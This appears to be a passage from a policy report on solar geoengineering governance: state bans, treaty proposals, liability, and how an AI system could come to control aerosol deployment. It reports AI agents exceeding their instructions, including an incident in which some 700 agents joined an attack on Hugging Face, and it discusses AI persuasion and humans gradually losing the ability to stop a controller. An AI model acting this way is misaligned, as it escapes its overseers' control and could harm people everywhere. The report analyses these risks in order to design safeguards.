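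Some states have gone further and banned the release of substances meant to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Tennessee did so in 2024. Florida followed in 2025 and made it a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Talati notes that calls for such bans partly reflect the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, whose believers think aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to control the weather. More proposals followed in 2026. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) lists one for South Carolina.

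These bans apply only within a state's borders. They can stop activities that have little effect on the global climate, such as a university testing a few kilograms of aerosol or a farmer paying for cloud seeding, but they cannot keep out a haze that aircraft release over the ocean.

In 2026, the House science committee asked the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which collects the reports, for a briefing on marine cloud brightening and the oversight of geoengineering, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026). Its letter raised concerns about the Alameda experiment but did not change the law.

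After the startup Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. Campaigners still cite the announcement as a ban, but the government does not appear to have followed it with a statute or detailed regulations. The announcement is therefore evidence of government policy, but weaker evidence of what a Mexican court would enforce.

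On 21 April 2026, national ministers in the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying solar radiation modification and for close monitoring of geoengineering, but not for a moratorium on research (*Council conclusions on EU Energy and Climate Diplomacy*, 2026). The EU's scientific advisers had made a similar recommendation in December 2024, urging the EU to negotiate a global regime and prevent deployment but leave room for limited outdoor studies (Climate Home News, *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say*). Council conclusions guide the EU's diplomacy but do not make it illegal for a European company to release particles.

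### Four proposals and their weak points

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper, *Solar Radiation Modification*, in May 2026. In its summary, which de Richter (2026) reposted to a discussion group, UNEP concluded that current science does not support the technology as a viable response to climate change. It also wrote that "precaution does not mean paralysis" and described research as a limited inquiry that needs global oversight.

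Both sides criticised the UNEP report. The non-use campaign objected that it recommends more research for problems that research cannot solve, such as who would control the temperature. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine objected to the report's subtitle. He argued that having too little evidence to justify deployment is different from having evidence that the technology cannot work, and that African researchers could lose their funding if people confuse the two. His distinction is sound, because climate models do predict cooling.

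**A non-use agreement**, which more than 600 academics support, would be the strictest option. Governments would promise not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy technology developed by others, or support it as a policy option in international bodies. The campaign for the agreement cites treaties against landmines and biological weapons as precedents, and says the agreement would not restrict ordinary climate science.

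Its main weakness is that the states most able to deploy could refuse to join, and members would then have given up much of the research they need to judge, detect or oppose someone else's programme. Portia Adade Williams, who studies technology policy in Ghana, warns that without research and open debate, Africa may face future decisions unprepared. The biological weapons treaty is also an imperfect precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret programme, although an SAI fleet would be much harder to hide.

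**A moratorium on deployment** that still allowed research, as the EU's ministers propose, would give time to study the risks without committing anyone to using the technology. Critics object that research creates companies, careers and equipment that depend on eventual deployment. Research is also hard to distinguish from deployment. For example, the flights for Reflective's proposed 25,000-tonne experiment would look much like the start of a deployment programme. A workable moratorium would need a limit in tonnes and a rule for ending the moratorium.

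**Research governance platforms** would set common standards for experiments without waiting for a treaty. They are needed because, according to Talati, no UN agency is both able and willing to set those standards. The American Geophysical Union announced one in February with scientific, policy and civil society groups (AGU, 2026).

Her two examples show what such standards might change. Harvard appointed an independent committee for its SCoPEx balloon project in 2019, five years after researchers first proposed the experiment. In 2021 the researchers called off an equipment test in Sweden after Sami leaders objected and the committee advised against it. The organisers of the Alameda salt-spray test made sure it was legal but did not consult residents first, and the city council stopped it. An earlier and more consistent process might have helped both teams, or shown them sooner that local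 people would refuse.

A voluntary platform governs only those who join it, so a company that writes its own rules can stay outside. The oversight committee at Britain's research agency, for instance, covers only projects the agency funds. The non-use campaign also argues that consulting people does not give them the power to refuse.

Horton and colleagues' finding about who could deploy is a reason for talks between the United States and China. An understanding between the two would be quicker to negotiate than a treaty among nearly 200 countries, and might keep either from mistaking the other's research for preparation to deploy. But the countries most exposed to a weaker monsoon would have no part in the talks. The two governments might also agree to deploy, and other countries could not easily stop them.

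### Testing the proposals against 2036

In October 2026 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches*, which presents four scenarios that governments can use to test such arrangements. Researchers interviewed over 100 people and held workshops with 130 more, while 22 experts analysed the main influences separately. All four scenarios are set in 2036, in a world that has stayed roughly on its current emissions path. Britain's research agency, which also funds solar geoengineering experiments, paid for the work.

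In the scenarios, rivalry between states, self-defence, anger about the cost of living and coalitions built on shared values shape the outcomes more than climate science does, and each complicates the proposals above. A non-use agreement might hold among countries with shared values, but a government that saw SAI as self-defence would be tempted to leave it. Rivalry would make talks between the United States and China more useful but harder to arrange. A moratorium might lose support if voters believed that cooling would lower food prices. These are inferences from the scenarios, not forecasts, and nobody can say which scenario is most likely.

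The report's most practical suggestion is independent monitoring. Countries that want to prevent SAI and those that want to use it both need to know who is releasing what, so they could build a monitoring system before they agree on whether SAI should be used. The experts also judged deployment defensible only alongside faster emissions cuts, a condition that no treaty in force imposes.

*From moratorium to mandate*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that Stardust's plan to sell its technology to governments is already turning solar geoengineering into a market. It compares this with AI, where private investment outpaced regulation. A single company could also work in both fields.

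### A company, an AI system and the open ocean

Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware flies American-registered aircraft from an airfield in a small country that welcomes the business. The aircraft release 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year over the mid-Atlantic, outside any country's territory. An AI system uses satellite data to set each day's release, and no person checks the decision. The programme would cool the planet by 0.007 to 0.017°C, based on Reflective's figures.

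The company might not have to report anything. The American statute covers weather modification in the United States, and the spraying takes place elsewhere, though lawyers could argue over whether the statute applies if the aircraft took off from Florida. No treaty requires the company itself to notify anyone. The United States and the host country would have a duty under customary international law to assess the risk and warn others, but only if significant harm was foreseeable, and they could argue that so little cooling would cause none. A new treaty on marine life in the high seas, in force since January 2026, requires its parties to assess some activities there. No one has tested whether that includes spraying 20 km above the water, and the United States has not ratified the treaty.

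Several governments could stop the flights, though most of the power lies with those that have an interest in the company.

| Country | What it could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aircraft are registered | Ground them | The company could register them elsewhere |
| Where the airfield is | Close the runway | The company could move |
| Where the company is incorporated | Pass a law against the programme or use sanctions | It may want the programme to continue |
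| One that fears losing rain | Protest, impose sanctions or, in some cases, sue a state | It has no right to seize or shoot down a foreign civil aircraft over the high seas |

In practice, the United States could end this programme quickly, because it controls both the registration and the company. A firm that expected trouble would choose countries less likely to object. The Security Council could also order states to act, unless a permanent member used its veto.

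The law is weakest on liability, because no treaty makes someone who cools the planet pay for the damage. A farmer in Niger could sue the company in a national court, but would have to prove that its particles caused the drought. With so little cooling, natural variation would make that practically impossible. According to Geoengineering News, Stardust's researchers propose particles with a built-in signature, so that inspectors could trace them to their source. The signature could not show how the particles affected rainfall.

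In an article described in the same newsletter, Luis Armando Martínez argues that Delaware company law could restrain private SAI because directors must oversee serious risks to their business. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore such risks, but any money they win normally goes to the company, not to the farmer. The host country and the United States would be responsible only if they themselves failed to take reasonable care. The AI system could not be liable because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

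### Would AI law reach it?

The EU AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in force, would probably not apply to this company. The Act covers firms outside the EU if people use their system's output inside the EU. Here the output is an instruction to release a certain amount of gas, and the aircraft follow that instruction over the Atlantic. The haze that later drifts over France is a consequence of the output, and a court would have to stretch the Act's wording to treat the haze as the output itself.

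A company directing climate intervention with AI from Paris would fall under the EU's AI Act but have few duties under it. The Act's strictest requirements, such as human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, policing and running electricity or water supplies, but the list does not mention changing the climate. The European Commission can add new uses only within the areas already listed, so to include climate intervention it would have to argue that the stratosphere is something like critical infrastructure. The Act would not apply if an air force ran the programme for military purposes.

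The Act's definition also leaves out simple software that only follows rules people have written. Kravitz and colleagues' controller, which has three targets and fixed gains, would probably fall outside that definition, even though it could set the dose for the whole planet.

If the company built its system on a powerful general-purpose model, the model's developer would also have duties. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of human control. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also covers developers of the largest models. A developer might respond by forbidding customers, in its contracts, to let its model run a climate programme unsupervised, but the company could avoid that restriction by using an openly available model.

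The country hosting the airfield could act more directly by allowing the flights only if a named person approved every dose and the company published the amounts. This would not require an AI law or a treaty, but the company could still look for a country with weaker requirements.

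## How an AI system could come to hold the decision

An AI system cannot own an aircraft or sign a contract in its own name, so any power it gained over the climate would come through people. It would in effect hold the decision on solar geoengineering if the officials with formal authority could no longer judge, change or stop what it proposed. Officials might trust an AI adviser they cannot check, or let software set the aerosol doses in a running programme until nobody can do it by hand. An AI agent might also pursue a climate goal itself, using money, contractors and persuasion. Nobody has seen any of this happen with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), so the evidence comes from other tasks.

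### An adviser that officials cannot check

An AI adviser would need the trust of a government that could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) to bring about its use, but would not need its own aircraft or money. Officials would have to pass on its recommendation, and ministers would have to accept it and pay for the programme.

People often trust automated advice too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, calls this automation bias and cites evidence from aviation and medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A minister could make the first kind of error by approving a harmful programme because a model recommended it, or the second by overlooking a risk to the monsoon because the model left it out.

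In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Checking advice on SAI would take much more effort than correcting a label, because it could require months of climate modelling.

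Language models also explain their advice fluently, which makes it seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, but otherwise they can increase it. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a biased model shifted their decisions about public spending towards its bias. They did so whatever their politics, and mostly without noticing. A ministry makes similar decisions, though its analysts and political opponents look for mistakes.

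Officials would be slow to learn from experience that an AI adviser was wrong about solar geoengineering. *Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance* (MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues, 2019) examined how soon people could have detected changes in Kravitz's simulated programme. The change in the temperature trend became statistically significant after about 10 years globally and after 20 years in South Asia. The change in South Asia's rainfall was still not significant by 2100, so an official could spend a whole career without finding out that the adviser was wrong about the monsoon.

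Governments could use such an adviser today, but Smith and Wagner estimate that the aircraft needed to carry out its advice would take seven years to develop. Scientists, opposition parties and other governments would have that time to find a mistake in it, provided they did not all rely on the same adviser.

### When many governments ask the same model

The table extends the earlier example of ten governments, each with a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to deploy, to cases where the governments share an adviser.

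| Where the governments' errors come from | Chance that at least one wrongly deploys | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Each government's own judgement | 40% | Less than 1 in 300,000 |
| Half from a shared adviser | 25% | 2.5% |
| Entirely from a shared adviser | 5% | 5% |

When governments share an AI adviser, the one most eager to deploy gets the same warning as the others, which can prevent it from making a mistake alone. But if the adviser is wrong, it misleads all of them. Even if the adviser accounts for only half of each government's risk of error, a majority vote loses most of its value as a safeguard.

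Using models from different companies would help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Governments that each picked the most accurate model would therefore tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave them worse off as a group.

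Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A standard formula shows how many independent advisers such a group is worth:

*independent advisers = number of advisers ÷ [1 + (number of advisers − 1) × correlation]*

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

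These figures are rough, because Spiro tested older models and part of the correlation comes from events nobody could have predicted. Jo (2026) also argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree too much depends on the questions asked and on how much agreement one would expect anyway. A shared adviser could still be worthwhile if it were much more accurate than the officials. If its error rate were 1%, the chance that at least one government wrongly deployed would fall to 1%.

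### A controller that nobody can replace

An AI controller would start with a job that people gave it. MacMartin and colleagues divide the choices in a programme into strategic ones, such as the target temperature, and operational ones, such as how much to release at each latitude this year. Politicians should make the strategic choices, but they are too slow for some of the operational ones. If they waited ten years to see the effect of a dose, their information would be five years old on average when they acted on it.

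A volcanic eruption would leave even less time. Operators should cut their releases within weeks to allow for the volcano's sulphur, and might also have to release more in the opposite hemisphere over the following year to keep the tropical rain belt in place. MacMartin and colleagues suggest that governments agree on the rules in advance and let technical experts apply them. They compare this with electricity grids, which computers and trained staff balance minute by minute, and with central banks, which set interest rates within limits fixed by politicians.

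The paper is about human experts, but the same reasoning could lead a government to use an AI system. The system would need measurements of the climate and authority to send dose instructions to the airfields. It would also depend on governments continuing to renew that authority and on crews continuing to fly.

The simplest controller would leave the decision with people, because anyone could check its calculations in a spreadsheet. The risk of losing human control would grow if governments added regional and seasonal targets, and then let the same system schedule flights and order sulphur. As experienced staff retired, their employers might see little reason to replace them. Twenty years later, a government could still have the legal right to overrule the system but have no one who could calculate a different dose.

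Human reviewers might not prevent this. Suppose a committee reviews one proposed dose a month and the system makes a serious error once in ten years. The committee would see 119 sound proposals for every bad one, and might stop looking closely. Its members might also feel less responsible for the decision. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites research finding that people feel less morally responsible, and behave less honestly, when they delegate an action to a machine.

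The system could also end up making political choices that nobody meant to give it. Moving some of the releases from 15° north to 15° south is an operational change, but it affects rainfall in the Sahel. MacMartin and colleagues accept that a strict separation between political and technical decisions is impossible.

Of the three possibilities, this one would bring an AI system closest to running a fleet, because aircraft would follow its instructions every day. But it can't begin until a government has built the fleet, and it won't happen if the government keeps people who can do the system's job.

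### An agent with a budget

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. To cool the planet without its owner's approval, it would need money and a person or company to sign contracts for it. It would also need aircraft operators, sulphur suppliers and airports willing to work for a customer they had never met.

There is good evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, even though agents recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face attack took place entirely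 on computers, where agents can act without human help, but cooling the planet would require the help of thousands of people for decades.

An agent might be good at winning that help, at least briefly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

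The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

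Persuading someone briefly might be enough to obtain one payment or signature, but a cooling programme would need support for decades. An AI agent could keep sending messages, though the people it targeted would also hear from others who disagreed. The experiments did not test officials deciding how to spend billions of dollars of public money.

Such an agent could perhaps arrange a stunt, such as Horton and Irvine's $30 million flight with 5 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Running a fleet would be much harder, because aerospace companies and airfields depend on governments that could refuse or stop the work. The agent's best plan would probably be to persuade a government to deploy, in which case it would face the same obstacles as an official adviser.

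### Switching off the controller without stopping the cooling

An AI system that both set the doses and scheduled the flights could be harder to stop safely than most harmful software, because switching it off could ground the fleet. A long enough interruption would cause a termination shock, and officials who suspected a fault might leave the system running because they feared the shock more.

A safe design would therefore let people disconnect the controller while the aircraft kept flying. The simplest fallback is to repeat the last dose that a person approved. In the ARISE-SAI simulations, the total release grew by about 0.3 million tonnes a year, so a dose frozen for one year would fall short by roughly that amount. By Reflective's figures, the missing gas would have provided at most about 0.05°C of cooling. A frozen dose would be a worse choice after a large eruption, when operators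 would need to cut the dose quickly.

Even if every flight stopped, the haze would last long enough for people to take over. The table combines Parker and Irvine's one-year timescale for the haze with the earlier calculation for a programme that masks 1°C of warming after a 50-year build-up.

| Time without flights | Haze left | Warming that has returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98% | Almost none |
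| 1 month | 92% | Almost none |
| 3 months | 78% | About 0.01°C |
| 6 months | 61% | About 0.05°C |
| 1 year | 37% | About 0.17°C |

People would have weeks to find out what had gone wrong and several months to resume the flights by hand.

A faster problem could develop without showing up in the global average. If only the southern flights stopped, about two-fifths of the southern haze would be gone after six months while the northern haze remained. The tropical rain belt would then tend to move south, away from the Sahel. The fallback therefore has to keep the haze balanced between the hemispheres.

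Manual operators would also need the controller's records, because each dose depends on the sum of past temperature errors. In the earlier example of a yearly update, a team without that sum would make only two-fifths of the right correction. The operators would also need to practise, for instance by running the programme without the AI system for a month each year.

### What AI adds if states decide

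A sceptic can argue that people and states would make the real decisions, and that AI would be one more tool for governments, like the climate models they already have.

Ministers have always relied on human experts whose work they cannot check, but those experts usually advise one government at a time and often disagree. A few AI models could advise most of the world's governments at once, which would weaken the protection that comes from separate judgements. However, Spiro found no clear sign that language models had influenced skilled human forecasters after ChatGPT's release, although his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

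Sceptics are right that the state owns the aircraft and can stop using any AI system. But that power is of little use if nobody can run the programme without the system and a long interruption would be dangerous. AI adds most to the risk here, because a government could lose control gradually without ever deciding to give it up. The sceptics' argument is much stronger if the government has a manual fallback that staff have practised using.

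A government that could stop a billionaire's aircraft could also stop an AI agent's, so sceptics are mostly right to doubt that an agent could deploy geoengineering on its own. But an agent could try to persuade many people with little effort, since it could hold thousands of conversations at once with officials, investors and voters. That could affect what a state decides, even though the state would still carry out the decision.

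### Safeguards on delegation

The most direct safeguard is to require a named person to authorise every change in dose. But approval can become a formality if the reviewer sees the system's answer first. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could calculate a dose with the simple controller and record it before seeing the AI system's proposal, then compare the two. Operators could also occasionally insert a deliberately wrong proposal to check that reviewers still catch mistakes.

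A volcanic eruption would leave less time for a full review, so governments could agree in advance how far operators may cut the dose before one takes place. Airfields could physically limit the amount released by storing only enough sulphur for the approved flights.

Published objectives would let outsiders see whether the system was still doing the job governments had set. They should include the targets, the baseline and the rules for adjusting the dose, and state in advance what evidence would justify changing a target. MacMartin and colleagues warn that if scientists monitor enough features of the climate, about 5% will appear to have changed significantly by chance. With 1,000 measurements, there would be around 50 false alarms, and an official or an AI system could use any of them to argue for a different dose.

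Governments should also not let the AI system that runs the flights judge whether the programme is working or should continue, because its mistakes about the climate would affect both that judgement and the amount of material it releases. A second AI model is only a partial check. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Human teams working with different climate models would provide a more independent check.

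The main safeguard for AI agents is to control what they can spend and sign. An agent working on climate policy could have access to data but no authority to hire or pay anyone. Aircraft operators and sulphur suppliers could also require a person to take legal responsibility for each order. That person would have to know what the order was for, because an agent could split a large project into small jobs that each looked harmless.
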